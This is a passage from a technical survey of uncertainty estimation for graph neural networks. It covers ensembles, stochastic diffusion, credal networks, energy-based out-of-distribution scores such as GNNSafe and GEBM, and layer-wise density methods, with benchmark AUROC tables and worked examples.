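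Even these gains came mostly from better predictions. For regression, Vieira and colleagues kept the ensemble's average prediction but replaced its variance with that of one randomly chosen member. On Artnetviews and QM9 the NLL hardly changed, so the disagreement between members contributed almost nothing. In classification, the epistemic part of the uncertainty rarely exceeded a tenth of the maximum possible entropy. Vieira and colleagues call this epistemic collapse.

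Disagreement among ensemble members did not become more useful under distribution shift. Vieira and colleagues trained on nodes with sparsely linked neighbourhoods and tested on nodes with densely linked ones, following the density split of Bazhenov and colleagues. On Artnetviews, the share of variance the ensemble explained fell from 60% to 36%, yet its likelihood gain over a single network stayed below 3%, and on Tolokers2 the gain was under 1%.

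Averaging the ensemble members' weights into one network generally gave worse results than a single member, so the members reach similar predictions with different weights.

#### A bound from smoothness

Vieira and colleagues attribute the members' agreement to message passing, which makes predictions similar at linked nodes. All members fit the training labels, so they agree at the labelled nodes. If each member's predictions also change little from one node to the next, the members cannot differ much at the nodes between the labelled ones.

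To make this precise, they measure the roughness of predictions $f$ by the Dirichlet energy, the sum of $(f_i-f_j)^2$ over all links. Let $\rho$ bound the members' average energy, and let $E_{\min}$ be the lowest energy that any predictions could have while matching the labels. If all members fit the labels exactly, the variance between members, summed over all nodes, satisfies

$$V\le\frac{\rho-E_{\min}}{\lambda_U}.$$

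Here $\lambda_U$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian restricted to the unlabelled nodes. It is small when some of them are poorly connected to the labelled nodes.

In a chain of three nodes with labels 0 and 1 at the ends, the smoothest prediction for the middle node is 0.5, so $E_{\min}=0.25+0.25=0.5$. The middle node has two links, so $\lambda_U=2$. If the average energy is at most 0.7, the variance at the middle node is at most $(0.7-0.5)/2=0.1$. The bound is looser when unlabelled nodes are farther from the labels. For one unlabelled node attached to a labelled one, $\lambda_U$ is 1. For a chain of ten unlabelled nodes attached to a labelled one, it is 0.022, which allows 45 times as much total variance.

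The theorem does not establish that $\rho$ is small for trained networks. A known result implies that the energy of a GCN's representations shrinks with depth, but only if the weights are not too large. The bound also cannot explain why Bayesian weights beat the ensemble on the traffic data, since it applies to both. Vieira and colleagues suggest that the ensemble's networks converge to nearly the same function, whereas sampling weights around one solution produces more of the disagreement that the bound permits. Chameleon, where the ensemble helped most, is heterophilic, so a good model there needs rougher predictions and the bound allows more disagreement.

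Weak disagreement might still rank nodes in a useful order, which NLL does not test. In *Graph Neural Stochastic Diffusion for Estimating Uncertainty in Node Classification* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the epistemic score of ten GCNs detected withheld classes on Amazon Computers with an AUROC of 79.5%, compared with 82.4% for the output entropy of a single GCN.

### Messages with a variance

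Instead of repeating the whole network, one can attach uncertainty to each message and update it along the edges. In the method of Xu and colleagues, called Bayesian uncertainty propagation, the representation of each node is a normal distribution with a mean and a variance in every dimension. The means travel as in a GCN. The variances follow the formula for conditioning one normal variable on others, which also underlies Gaussian processes:

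$$\widehat{\mathrm{var}}(i)=\mathrm{var}(i)-\sum_{j\in N(i)}\frac{\mathrm{cov}(i,j)^2}{\mathrm{var}(j)},\qquad \mathrm{cov}(i,j)=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{var}(i)\,\mathrm{var}(j)}{\gamma\,d_id_j}},$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of node $i$ and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correlation. A learned matrix and an activation function then turn the result into the variance for the next layer. The step needs one sum over each node's neighbours, so its cost is similar to that of a GCN layer.

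Xu and colleagues intend a node's uncertainty to fall as it gains neighbours and to rise when those neighbours are uncertain. The printed formula does only the first. Substituting the covariance gives

$$\widehat{\mathrm{var}}(i)=\mathrm{var}(i)\Big(1-\sum_{j\in N(i)}\frac{1}{\gamma\,d_id_j}\Big),$$

from which the neighbours' variances have disappeared. A certain neighbour and an uncertain one have the same effect, contrary to Axiom 2 of Stadler and colleagues. The benefit of extra neighbours also levels off. With $\gamma=1$ and neighbours that each have $d_j=4$, one neighbour lowers the variance by 12.5%, ten by 22.7% and a hundred by 24.8%.

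The variance also enters the training loss. The probability that the true class $y$ scores higher than another class $c$ is $\Phi\big((m_y-m_c)/\sqrt{\sigma_y^2+\sigma_c^2}\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $m$ and $\sigma^2$ are the means and variances of the two scores. If the true class's mean is higher by 2, this probability is 97.7% when the variances sum to 1, but only 76.0% when they sum to 8. Raising it therefore requires lower variance or a larger difference between the means.

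On Cora with 20 labels per class, the method had an ECE of 6.8% and an accuracy of 78.6%, close to the GCN's. Its largest class probability averaged 74% for papers from known classes and 60% for papers from a withheld class. Xu and colleagues do not report an AUROC for this test, which prevents a direct comparison with GPN.

### Diffusion with random noise

Graph neural stochastic diffusion (GNSD), the method of Lin and colleagues, adds noise to the representations themselves. It treats message passing as a diffusion process that runs for a fixed time in small steps of length $\tau$. One step is

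$$H_{n+1}=H_n+\tau\,\big(\tilde A(H_n)-I\big)H_n+g(H_n)\,\Delta W_n .$$

The step updates the current representations $H_n$ of all nodes. The middle term moves each node a fraction $\tau$ of the way towards a weighted average of its neighbours, with learned attention weights in $\tilde A$. The last term adds normally distributed noise $\Delta W_n$, scaled by a second network $g$, so the new representations are random. If a node's value is 2, its neighbours average 6, and $\tau=0.25$, the middle term moves the node to 3. If $g$ gives the noise a scale of 0.4, the standard deviation around 3 is $0.4\sqrt{0.25}=0.2$.

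After the last step, a small network converts the representations into class probabilities. Repeated runs give different results for the same node. The average entropy of the class probabilities is the aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the final representations is the epistemic uncertainty. GNSD needs several runs per prediction but only one trained model.

The noise is correlated across nodes. Its covariance is proportional to the graph Laplacian, whose entries for linked nodes are negative. For two nodes linked only to each other, the correlation is −1, so noise that raises one lowers the other, and averaging the two in the next step partly cancels the noise. Lin and colleagues want linked nodes to have similar uncertainty, and this covariance can give them similar variances, but it also means their random errors tend to have opposite signs.

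Exact sampling requires all the eigenvectors of the Laplacian and ran out of memory on OGBN Arxiv. Lin and colleagues therefore approximate the noise with one multiplication by a sparse matrix, which lowered the AUROC for withheld classes on Amazon Computers only from 95.1% to 94.1%, compared with 88.8% for GPN. When they mixed the features with random numbers, GNSD reached 96.0% and GPN 87.9%. One pass through the training data took 0.92 seconds for GNSD, 0.64 for GPN and 1.53 for the ensemble of ten GCNs.

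Bergna, Calvo Ordoñez and colleagues later added a Bayesian prior and posterior over the random paths in this design (*Uncertainty Modeling in Graph Neural Networks via Stochastic Differential Equations*, 2025). *Hypergraph Neural Stochastic Diffusion* (2026) extends the idea to hypergraphs, whose edges can join more than two nodes.

### Choosing how the noise is correlated

Xu and Markovich (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation on Graphs with Structure Informed Stochastic Partial Differential Equations*, replace the Laplacian covariance with the Matérn kernel of Borovitskiy and colleagues. With a simple solver, one step becomes

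$$H_{n+1}=H_n+\tau\,\mathrm{GNN}\big(F(H_n)+G(H_n)\,\xi_n\big),\qquad \xi_n\sim\mathcal N\Big(0,\;t_n\big(\tfrac{2\nu}{\kappa^2}I+\Delta\big)^{-\nu}\Big).$$

$F$ and $G$ are small networks applied to each node, and $t_n$ is the time reached so far. The noise now passes through a graph network before it reaches the representations.

Under this kernel, linked nodes receive positively correlated noise. With $\kappa^2=2$, the correlation between two nodes linked only to each other is 0.15 for $\nu=0.1$, 0.50 for $\nu=1$ and 0.72 for $\nu=10$. A smaller $\nu$ weakens the correlation between neighbours but makes it fade more slowly with distance. Xu and Markovich argue that such long-range dependence suits graphs where a neighbour's label gives little information about a node's own label. They measure this by label informativeness, the share of a node's label entropy that knowing one neighbour's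 label removes. It is 0.59 on Cora, 0.11 on roman-empire and zero on the synthetic graph minesweeper. The best values of $\nu$ were lower on graphs with lower label informativeness.

Exact sampling takes as much computation as an exact graph Gaussian process. For large graphs, Xu and Markovich therefore approximate the kernel by a polynomial of degree 30 to 100 in the Laplacian, with one sparse multiplication per degree. As printed, this method multiplies independent noise by the kernel matrix instead of its square root, so the resulting covariance is the square of the kernel, which is equivalent to doubling the exponent $\nu$.

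Xu and Markovich tested withheld classes, altered links and noisy features on eight graphs. With three metrics per test, their method came first or second in 71 of 72 comparisons. For withheld classes on Cora, its AUROC was 96.9%, compared with 95.8% for GNSD. The gap was wider on roman-empire, at 69.5% and 56.4%, but using only the largest softmax probability gave 66.7%. On amazon-ratings, their method reached only 54.2%. The comparison may also understate GNSD's performance, because Xu and Markovich describe its score as aleatoric, whereas Lin and colleagues recommend the epistemic score for this task.

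Part of the benefit may come from better connections rather than randomness. Xu and Markovich used the kernel to rewire four graphs, removing links with low covariance and joining pairs with high covariance, then trained an ordinary GCN without noise. Its AUROC for withheld classes rose from 48.7% to 64.9% on tolokers and from 53.2% to 64.5% on roman-empire.

### Sets of class distributions

The methods above represent uncertainty by a distribution over class probabilities. *Credal Graph Neural Networks* (Tolloso and Bacciu, 2025) instead uses a set of class distributions, called a credal set, without ranking them by likelihood. The network outputs a lower and an upper probability for each class, and the set contains every class distribution within those limits.

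For each class $c$, the output layer computes a midpoint $m_c$ and a half-width $h_c\ge0$. A modified softmax turns them into the limits

$$q_c^L=\frac{e^{m_c-h_c}}{e^{m_c-h_c}+\sum_{k\ne c}e^{m_k+h_k}},\qquad q_c^U=\frac{e^{m_c+h_c}}{e^{m_c+h_c}+\sum_{k\ne c}e^{m_k-h_k}}.$$

The highest entropy of any distribution in the set is the total uncertainty, the lowest is the aleatoric uncertainty, and the difference is the epistemic uncertainty. For two classes with midpoints of 1 and 0 and half-widths of 0.5, the probability of the first class ranges from 50% to 88.1%. The entropies at these limits are 0.693 and 0.365, so the epistemic uncertainty is 0.328. With half-widths of zero, the set contains only one distribution, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero.

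A set never has lower epistemic uncertainty than a narrower set inside it, but its position also matters. An interval from 40% to 60% has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.020, while one of the same width from 80% to 100% has 0.500. The measure therefore weights doubt about a nearly certain prediction far more heavily than doubt about an ambiguous one.

To keep the intervals from collapsing, training uses a loss with two parts. The first applies cross-entropy to the upper limits at all labelled nodes. The second applies it to the lower limits, but only at the labelled nodes with the highest loss, which stand in for data from a shifted distribution. The output layer also receives each node's original features and its representations from every layer, because on heterophilic graphs later mixing can erase information present in earlier layers.

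Tolloso and Bacciu withheld classes on six graphs. The table gives AUROCs in percent, with the aleatoric score before the slash and the epistemic score after it, and the F1 score on known classes, which measures classification quality. For the credal network, this is the F1 score of its lower limits.

| Dataset | AUROC: ensemble | AUROC: credal | F1: plain network | F1: credal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
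| Chameleon | 74.0 / 30.2 | 72.4 / 77.7 | 57.6 | 42.8 |
| Squirrel | 58.3 / 59.1 | 73.9 / 77.0 | 46.5 | 39.7 |
| arXiv, by year | 58.2 / 65.5 | 65.8 / 63.8 | 51.8 | 52.4 |
| Patents, by date | 48.2 / 60.4 | 70.8 / 60.1 | 53.4 | 49.3 |
| Coauthor | 95.3 / 94.8 | 86.6 / 70.9 | 95.2 | 75.4 |
| Reddit2 | 58.8 / 72.1 | 66.4 / 67.3 | 79.5 | 23.8 |

The credal network performed best on the first four graphs, which are heterophilic, although its lead on arXiv was only 0.3 points. The ensemble performed best on the two homophilic graphs. The better of the credal network's two scores also varies from graph to graph.

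Ensembles look stronger here than in the study by Vieira and colleagues. One likely reason is that Tolloso and Bacciu chose the members from 100 networks with different settings, such as the number of layers and the type of graph convolution, whereas Vieira and colleagues varied only the random start of training. AUROC also depends only on ranking, so it can be high even when the ensemble members barely disagree.

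The credal network's detection scores come with worse classification, especially when there are many classes. On Reddit2, which has 30 known classes, the F1 score fell from 79.5% to 23.8%. The comparison also favours the credal network because Tolloso and Bacciu chose its settings by how well its epistemic score detected withheld classes on validation nodes, but chose those of the plain networks and ensembles by F1 score. A user who cannot anticipate the shift has no validation nodes from the withheld classes.

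## Scores computed after training: energies and densities at several scales

A score computed after training avoids the credal network's loss of accuracy, because it leaves the classifier and its predictions unchanged. It also takes little computation, since the trained network already produces most of the inputs.

### The energy of a node

Before the softmax, a GNN gives each node one raw score $s_c$ for each class. The energy of the node is

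$$E=-\ln\sum_c e^{s_c}.$$

If one score is well above the others, the energy is close to minus that score. Low energy is meant to indicate a familiar node. With two classes, the scores (5, 0) and (1, −4) both give the first class a probability of 99.3%, but their energies are −5.0 and −1.0. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, whereas the energy also depends on their overall size.

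*Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that this size is informative because ordinary training lowers the energy of familiar nodes. The argument holds only in part. If a training step could change one node's scores freely, its energy would change in proportion to $\sum_c p_c^2-p_y$, where $p_c$ are the predicted probabilities and $y$ is the true class. With two classes and $p_y=0.9$ this is −0.08, so the energy falls, but with $p_y=0.3$ it is 0.28 and the energy rises. By the end of training the network classifies most labelled nodes correctly, so the argument holds for those nodes. It does not show that unfamiliar nodes keep a high energy, because all nodes share the same weights.

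Their method, GNNSafe, spreads the energies along the edges:

$$E^{(k)}=\eta\,E^{(k-1)}+(1-\eta)\,T E^{(k-1)}.$$

$T$ averages over a node's neighbours, as in the PageRank walk. Wu and colleagues use two steps with $\eta=0.5$, so a node with energy −2 whose neighbours all have −8 moves to −5 in the first step. Unlike personalised PageRank, this rule never adds back a node's original value, so with enough steps all nodes in a connected graph end up with the same energy. When Wu and colleagues increased the number of steps from 1 to 64, the AUROC rose and then fell.

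The table gives AUROCs in percent. GPN ran out of memory on arXiv.

| OOD nodes | Energy | GNNSafe | GPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora with random links | 71.7 | 87.5 | 77.5 |
| Cora with interpolated features | 86.2 | 93.4 | 85.9 |
| Cora, withheld classes | 91.4 | 92.8 | 90.3 |
| Twitch users from other regions | 51.2 | 66.8 | 51.7 |
| arXiv papers after 2017 | 64.2 | 71.1 | – |

Spreading helped most with random links and on Twitch. In both tests the OOD nodes form a separate graph, so all their neighbours are OOD and averaging cannot mix the two groups. A single corrupted paper among clean ones would be harder to detect.

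Yang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs*, point out that adding a constant to all of a node's scores changes its energy but not its training loss. For example, the scores (5, 0) and (1, −4) give the same loss but different energies. Some nodes can therefore have extreme energies for no good reason, and GNNSafe passes these on to their neighbours.

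Their remedy, NodeSafe, adds two penalties in training. One limits how much the length of the score vector varies between nodes, and the other does the same for the sum of the scores. They state that if every score vector has length $M$, each energy lies within $M/\sqrt C$ of $-\ln C$. The upper limit is right, but the lower limit is too high. With two classes and $M=10$ it would be −7.8, but the scores (10, 0) have an energy of −10.0. A correct lower limit is $-(M+\ln C)$, so equal lengths do keep the energies bounded.

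NodeSafe raised the AUROC from 66.8% to 90.0% on Twitch, but only from 71.1% to 72.4% on arXiv. Averaged over the three Cora tests, GNNSafe scored 91.3% and NodeSafe 94.4%. Used alone, the penalty on length gave 92.6%, while the penalty on the sum, which addresses the added constant directly, gave only 69.3%. Both penalties require further training, so NodeSafe cannot score an existing classifier as it is.

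### Three energies and the order of operations

GNNSafe computes one score, at the scale of a node's surroundings. GPN computes two, from feature evidence and aggregated evidence, but leaves the user to choose between them. The graph energy-based model (GEBM) of Fuchsgruber and colleagues combines three energies into one score. It starts from the second run described earlier, in which every node is linked only to itself, so its class scores depend only on its own features. $P$ denotes spreading along the edges, for which their experiments use ten steps of a smoothing rule like GNNSafe's.

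- Independent energy involves no spreading: $E_I=-\ln\sum_c e^{s_c}$.
- Local energy spreads the scores of each class and then combines the classes: $E_L=-\ln\sum_c e^{P s_c}$.
- Group energy combines the classes first and then spreads the result: $E_G=P\big[-\ln\sum_c e^{s_c}\big]$.

The order matters when neighbours disagree. Suppose two papers, A and B, are linked and $P$ averages them equally. The table gives the energies at A. Scores of (0, 0) represent a paper with unfamiliar features.

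| Scores at A | Scores at B | Independent | Local | Group | Soft maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 0) | (8, 0) | −8.0 | −8.0 | −8.0 | −6.9 |
| (8, 0) | (0, 8) | −8.0 | −4.7 | −8.0 | −4.6 |
| (8, 0) | (0, 0) | −8.0 | −4.0 | −4.3 | −3.5 |
| (0, 0) | (8, 0) | −0.7 | −4.0 | −4.3 | −0.6 |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.4 |

In the second row, both papers are familiar but belong to different classes. Spreading first gives class scores of (4, 4), and the energy rises to −4.7. Combining first gives each paper an energy of −8.0, so the average is also −8.0. Local energy therefore treats a conflict between neighbours as epistemic uncertainty, as LOP-GPN does. Group energy is unaffected by the conflict and rises only when the surroundings are unfamiliar.

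The last column combines the three:

$$E_{\text{GEBM}}=\ln\big(e^{E_I}+e^{E_L}+e^{E_G}\big).$$

This soft maximum is close to the largest of the three energies, so a high energy at one scale is enough to raise the score. But group energy has little influence on it. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex, so local energy is never below group energy if the spreading weights sum to one. In that case, including group energy can raise the soft maximum by at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. This may be why Fuchsgruber and colleagues found that a plain sum of the three energies, which they used in their experiments, worked better.

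### Why raw energies fail far from the data

Because a ReLU network is linear within each region of the feature space, the class scores rise or fall at a constant rate far from the origin. If any score rises, the energy goes to minus infinity. For example, with one feature $x$ and class scores $2x$ and $-2x$, the energy is −6 at $x=3$ and −2,000 at $x=1000$, so the more extreme input looks far more familiar. On CoraML, the raw energy of a GCN detected normally distributed features with an AUROC of 25.7%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

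For the energy to define a probability density proportional to $e^{-E}$, the integral of $e^{-E}$ over all possible features must be finite. Fuchsgruber and colleagues estimate how likely this is if each class score is equally likely to rise or fall. In one unbounded region, all $C$ scores fall with probability $(1/2)^C$. With $L'$ such regions, the probability that they fall everywhere is

$$(1/2)^{C\,L'}.$$

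For seven classes and ten regions, this probability is about $10^{-21}$. The formula is only approximate, because it treats the regions as independent although they share weights. For a purely linear network the true probability is zero, since a score that falls in one direction rises in the opposite one. Training makes the problem worse by pushing one class score up at every labelled node.

GEBM corrects the energy with a Gaussian regulariser. For each class, it fits a normal distribution to the labelled nodes of that class and penalises distance from it:

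$$\hat E_c=-s_c-\gamma\ln\mathcal N(s_c\mid\mu_c,\Sigma_c).$$

The logarithm of a normal density falls with the square of the distance from the mean, so this fall eventually outweighs any linear rise in the score. In the one-feature example, if the labelled nodes of each class have a mean score of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, and $\gamma=1$, the penalty at $x=1000$ raises the energy from −2,000 to almost two million. In practice, Fuchsgruber and colleagues fit the normal distributions to the 64 hidden units before the output layer. They choose $\gamma$ so that the two terms have a similar range on the training nodes.

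The paper gives a proof that the density goes to zero along almost every straight line away from the origin, but the proof has the same gap that Hart and colleagues found in GPN's guarantee, because the penalty stops growing wherever all hidden units are off.

A further theorem, that the regularised density has a finite integral over the feature space, cannot hold when a node has more features than the first layer has units. For example, if there are two features and the scores depend on only one, the density is constant in the other and its integral over the plane is infinite. A CoraML paper has 2,879 word features and the network has 64 hidden units, so the features can change in at least 2,815 independent directions without affecting any score. These directions are a negligible share of all directions, so the result about straight lines can still hold, but a shift along one of them goes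 undetected however large it is.

### From energies to counts

The softmax probability $e^{s_c}/\sum_k e^{s_k}$ equals the Dirichlet mean $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$ if $\alpha_c=e^{s_c}$. The exponentials of the class scores can therefore serve as pseudo-counts, and the energy is minus the logarithm of their sum. The scores (8, 0) correspond to counts of 2,981 and 1. The unit of these counts is arbitrary too, because adding a constant to all scores multiplies every count by the same factor.

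Under this correspondence, local energy averages the logarithms of the class counts, like the GPN variant that spreads log-counts, and group energy averages the logarithm of the total count. GPN averages the counts themselves. For the familiar paper beside an unfamiliar one, this gives (1,491, 1), which corresponds to an energy of −7.3 instead of −4.0 or −4.3. The familiar paper's large counts dominate GPN's average, so the unfamiliar paper's small counts hardly affect it.

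For classification, Fuchsgruber and colleagues use the corrected counts as GPN does:

$$\alpha_c=\alpha_c^{\text{prior}}+P\big[e^{-\hat E_c}/Z\big],$$

where $Z$ is a normalising constant. As in GPN, a corrupted node's near-zero counts favour no class. Raw class scores have no limit, so no fixed number of spreading steps can dilute every possible corruption.

Corrupted nodes can greatly worsen predictions for clean ones. Fuchsgruber and colleagues replaced the features of half the nodes in Coauthor Physics, a network of researchers, with normally distributed noise. They then measured the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label, on the other half. The score rose from 0.11 to 0.73 for a plain GCN but stayed at 0.14 for GPN.

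As the share of noisy nodes increased, the accuracy of ordinary classifiers fell quickly, while predictions from GEBM's counts stayed about as accurate as GPN's. GPN was less accurate than GEBM on clean data. The weight $\gamma$ sets the balance between accuracy on clean nodes and robustness to noise, and the user can change it without retraining the network. A user who cares only about clean data can keep the original softmax predictions and use GEBM only to estimate uncertainty.

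### What the combined score detects

Fuchsgruber and colleagues tested seven kinds of shift on eight datasets, removing the OOD nodes and their edges during training. The table gives AUROCs in percent on CoraML. "Raw energy" is the energy of the ordinary GCN.

| OOD nodes | Raw energy | Independent | Local | Group | GEBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last three classes | 89.9 | 81.8 | 87.5 | 92.8 | 91.6 |
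| Most heterophilic classes | 88.4 | 78.5 | 86.9 | 90.2 | 89.5 |
| Random words at their usual frequencies | 67.3 | 87.1 | 57.4 | 55.5 | 77.7 |
| Coin-flip features | 58.6 | 99.5 | 57.9 | 60.9 | 94.5 |
| Normally distributed features | 25.7 | 96.3 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 86.4 |
| Nodes with few same-class neighbours | 71.2 | 69.0 | 81.3 | 71.8 | 76.7 |
| Nodes with low PageRank | 74.2 | 63.9 | 51.0 | 49.5 | 57.7 |

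Each component detects the shifts at its own scale. Independent energy is best for corrupted features, group energy for new classes, and local energy for nodes whose neighbours belong to other classes. The combined score is not the best for any shift, but it avoids the failures of the others except on low PageRank. That suits a user who does not know which shift to expect. GPN's aggregated evidence scored 88.1% for the last three classes, but only 51.5% to 55.5% for coin-flip features, normal noise and nodes with few same-class neighbours. Without the regulariser, GEBM's AUROC for normal noise was 1.2%.

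Fuchsgruber and colleagues report that GEBM gave the best separation of any method on six of the seven kinds of shift. It also had the best average rank on all eight datasets, and its mean AUROC was 5.8 to 10.9 points above the raw energy's. But on Amazon Photos, for example, GPN detected the withheld classes with an AUROC of 87.3%, compared with 83.6% for GEBM. When the OOD nodes stayed in the graph during training, GPN and the model of Zhao and colleagues outranked GEBM on two datasets.

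GEBM does poorly on one kind of shift, towards nodes with low PageRank. A GCN's symmetric matrix gives larger scores to well-connected nodes, so the raw energy partly reflects how many links a node has. Fuchsgruber and colleagues doubt that a classifier should be less confident about a node merely because it has few links. But under homophily, a paper with two citations offers less evidence about its topic than one with fifty, so the test has some value.

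GEBM can be applied to any trained GNN that outputs class scores, but its performance depends on the architecture. In a comparison of architectures on CoraML with normally distributed features, its AUROC was 86.6% with a GCN and 76.5% with an attention network, but only 54.7% with GraphSAGE and 53.6% with GIN, little better than guessing.

### Where linked nodes usually differ

Roman-empire is a graph whose nodes are the words of a Wikipedia article and whose classes are their grammatical roles. Only 5% of its edges join nodes of the same class, so the case in the second row of the table of energies, two confident neighbours of different classes, is normal in this graph. Ordinary nodes then have high local energy, and an anomalous node may look safer than they do. GPN also relies on homophily, because it averages counts across neighbours.

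*Uncertainty Estimation for Heterophilic Graphs Through the Lens of Information Theory*, by Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger, Bordne and Günnemann (2025), starts from what each layer of a GNN retains about a node's label. In a network for data without edges, each layer uses only the output of the previous one, so information about the label can only be lost. This result is called the data processing inequality. In a GNN, each layer also brings in nodes one link farther away, so information can increase:

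$$I(Y;Z^{(i+1)})=I(Y;Z^{(i)})-\Delta_-+\Delta_+ .$$

Here $I(Y;Z^{(i)})$ is the reduction in uncertainty about the label $Y$ from knowing the node's representation $Z^{(i)}$ after layer $i$. $\Delta_+$ is the gain from newly reached nodes. $\Delta_-$ is the net loss of information about the nodes already within reach. This loss can be negative, because message passing may restore information that the node has lost but that is still present in its neighbours' representations.

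How much a layer can gain depends on whether the new nodes repeat what is already known. Let $G_{\text{new}}$ be the features of the newly reached nodes, and $G_{\text{old}}$ those of the node itself and everything nearer. The paper proves that

$$\Delta_+\le I(Y;G_{\text{new}})-h,\qquad h=I(G_{\text{new}};G_{\text{old}})-I(G_{\text{new}};G_{\text{old}}\mid Y).$$

The quantity $h$, called information homophily, measures how much information about the label the two sets share.

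Suppose there are two equally common classes, and each node's only feature reveals its class. If neighbours always share a class, $I(Y;G_{\text{new}})$ and $h$ are both one bit, so the neighbour adds no information. Now suppose each node has a random type, 0 or 1, and a node's class depends on whether its type matches its neighbour's. The neighbour's type alone reveals nothing about the class, but $h$ is minus one bit, so the next layer can gain one bit.

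Heterophily in the usual sense does not guarantee such a gain. If neighbours in the first example always belong to opposite classes, the graph is completely heterophilic, but $h$ is still one bit and the neighbour is still redundant. The argument for heterophilic graphs therefore assumes that neighbours of other classes usually contribute different information. One cannot check this assumption directly on real graphs, because computing $h$ requires the joint distribution of features and labels.

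### One density over all layers

If each layer holds different information, a density fitted to one layer will miss some of it. The method proposed in 2025, joint latent density estimation (JLDE), therefore joins the representations from all layers into one long vector $\mathbf z_v$. Before that, principal component analysis shortens each layer's part while keeping at least 95% of its variance. The uncertainty is the squared average distance to the five nearest training nodes:

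$$u(v)=\Big(\frac15\sum_{t\in \mathrm{NN}_5(v)}\lVert\mathbf z_v-\mathbf z_t\rVert\Big)^2 .$$

"Nearest" refers to distance between these vectors, not along links. JLDE does not average uncertainty along edges, so it does not require linked nodes to be similar.

Measuring distance over all layers jointly can reveal unusual combinations of layer outputs. Suppose each of two layers produces one number, and the training nodes lie at (0, 0) and (10, 10). A new node at (0, 10) is at distance zero from the nearest training node in each layer separately, but in the joint space it is 10 away from both training nodes. In the experiments on Roman-empire and Amazon-ratings, the joint distance detected withheld classes better than any single layer or the sum of the layers' separate distances. On CoraML, the last layer alone did about as well.

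The next table compares the AUROCs, in percent, of scores computed from the same type of network, a GCN with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. "Similar noise" means random features that imitate the training features. Amazon-ratings is a product graph in which 38% of edges join nodes of the same class.

| Score | Roman-empire: withheld classes | Roman-empire: similar noise | Amazon-ratings: withheld classes | Amazon-ratings: similar noise | CoraML: withheld classes | CoraML: similar noise |
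|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 72.5 | 81.3 | 48.9 | 56.1 | 76.0 | 53.3 |
| GNNSafe | 64.8 | 73.4 | 48.0 | 55.3 | 80.7 | 51.0 |
| GEBM | 53.6 | 66.4 | 49.9 | 47.1 | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| Ensemble of ten | 76.2 | 78.2 | 57.9 | 63.6 | 81.4 | 52.8 |
| JLDE | 76.9 | 93.8 | 61.2 | 65.4 | 80.8 | 54.9 |

On Roman-empire, GNNSafe lowered the AUROC for withheld classes by 8 points by spreading the energy, and GEBM scored 19 points below the plain energy. JLDE was best on both heterophilic graphs, although its lead over the ensemble for withheld classes on Roman-empire was under one point. It detected normally distributed features with an AUROC of 100.0% on Roman-empire and 99.2% on Amazon-ratings. Xu and Markovich's stochastic diffusion also targets graphs where a node's neighbours reveal little about its label, but it changes the network itself.

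Two smaller heterophilic graphs, Chameleon and Squirrel, fit the argument less well. Only 24% of edges in Chameleon and 21% in Squirrel join nodes of the same class, yet GEBM performed well on both. With the same network, its average rank over the shifts was 2.8 on Chameleon and 2.5 on Squirrel, compared with 2.5 for JLDE on both. A low share of same-class edges is therefore not enough to predict that spreading will fail.

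JLDE's running time depends mainly on the search for the nearest training nodes. It took 0.27 seconds on CoraML, compared with 0.66 for GEBM and 1.53 for the ensemble. On Amazon-ratings, which has a much larger training set, it took 5.3 seconds, compared with 47.5 for the ensemble. Replacing the nearest-neighbour distance with a kernel density gave similar results, but using one normal distribution per class gave worse ones. With another network on Roman-empire, the normal distributions detected withheld classes with an AUROC of 74.6%, compared with 81.5% for nearest neighbours.

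On homophilic graphs, JLDE roughly matches other scores computed from the same network, but a different model may do better. The model of Zhao and colleagues detected CoraML's withheld classes with an AUROC of 87.2%, compared with JLDE's 80.8%. The choice of network also affects which score is best. GPRGNN learns a weight, which can be negative, for neighbours at each distance. With GPRGNN, GEBM's average rank was 1.8 on both CoraML and PubMed, while JLDE's was 3.0 on CoraML and 3.8 on PubMed.

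## Measured behaviour under shift: detection, accuracy and calibration

Under distribution shift, a model may flag a corrupted paper but misclassify it, or classify it correctly without flagging it. It may also lose accuracy but stay calibrated, because its confidence falls too. A good result on detection, accuracy or calibration is weak evidence about the other two, and few experiments check all three on the same shift.

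### The GPN experiments of 2021

Earlier studies of uncertainty on graphs had mostly reported classification accuracy. Stadler and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimates, comparing GPN with 13 baselines on eight datasets. For each of seven datasets, they drew ten random splits, with 5% of nodes for training, 15% for validation and 80% for testing, and trained most models from ten random starts per split. The eighth, OGBN Arxiv, has a fixed split by publication year, so they ran each model on it ten times.

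The table gives AUROCs in percent for the three datasets in the main results. The tests with corrupted features changed one node at a time and compared its uncertainty with that of the unchanged node. The last column is the highest AUROC among the baselines in those results, using the better of each baseline's two scores.

| Shift | Dataset | GPN: feature evidence | GPN: aggregated evidence | Best baseline |
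|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld classes | CoraML | 80.95 | 86.28 | 83.15 |
| Withheld classes | Amazon Photos | 76.57 | 91.98 | 88.53 |
| Withheld classes | OGBN Arxiv | 62.17 | 74.82 | 72.44 |
| Coin-flip features | CoraML | 89.47 | 55.23 | 66.26 |
| Coin-flip features | Amazon Photos | 75.24 | 60.52 | 59.07 |
| Coin-flip features | OGBN Arxiv | 93.05 | 55.82 | 51.31 |
| Normally distributed features | CoraML | 100.00 | 56.51 | 71.06 |
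| Normally distributed features | Amazon Photos | 100.00 | 61.89 | 69.01 |
| Normally distributed features | OGBN Arxiv | 95.54 | 55.85 | 66.44 |

Which of GPN's two scores works better depends on the shift, because averaging over neighbours helps when the neighbours are also unfamiliar but hides a single corrupted paper among clean ones. GPN beats every baseline in the table if the user picks the better score, but falls below the best baseline in seven of the nine rows otherwise.

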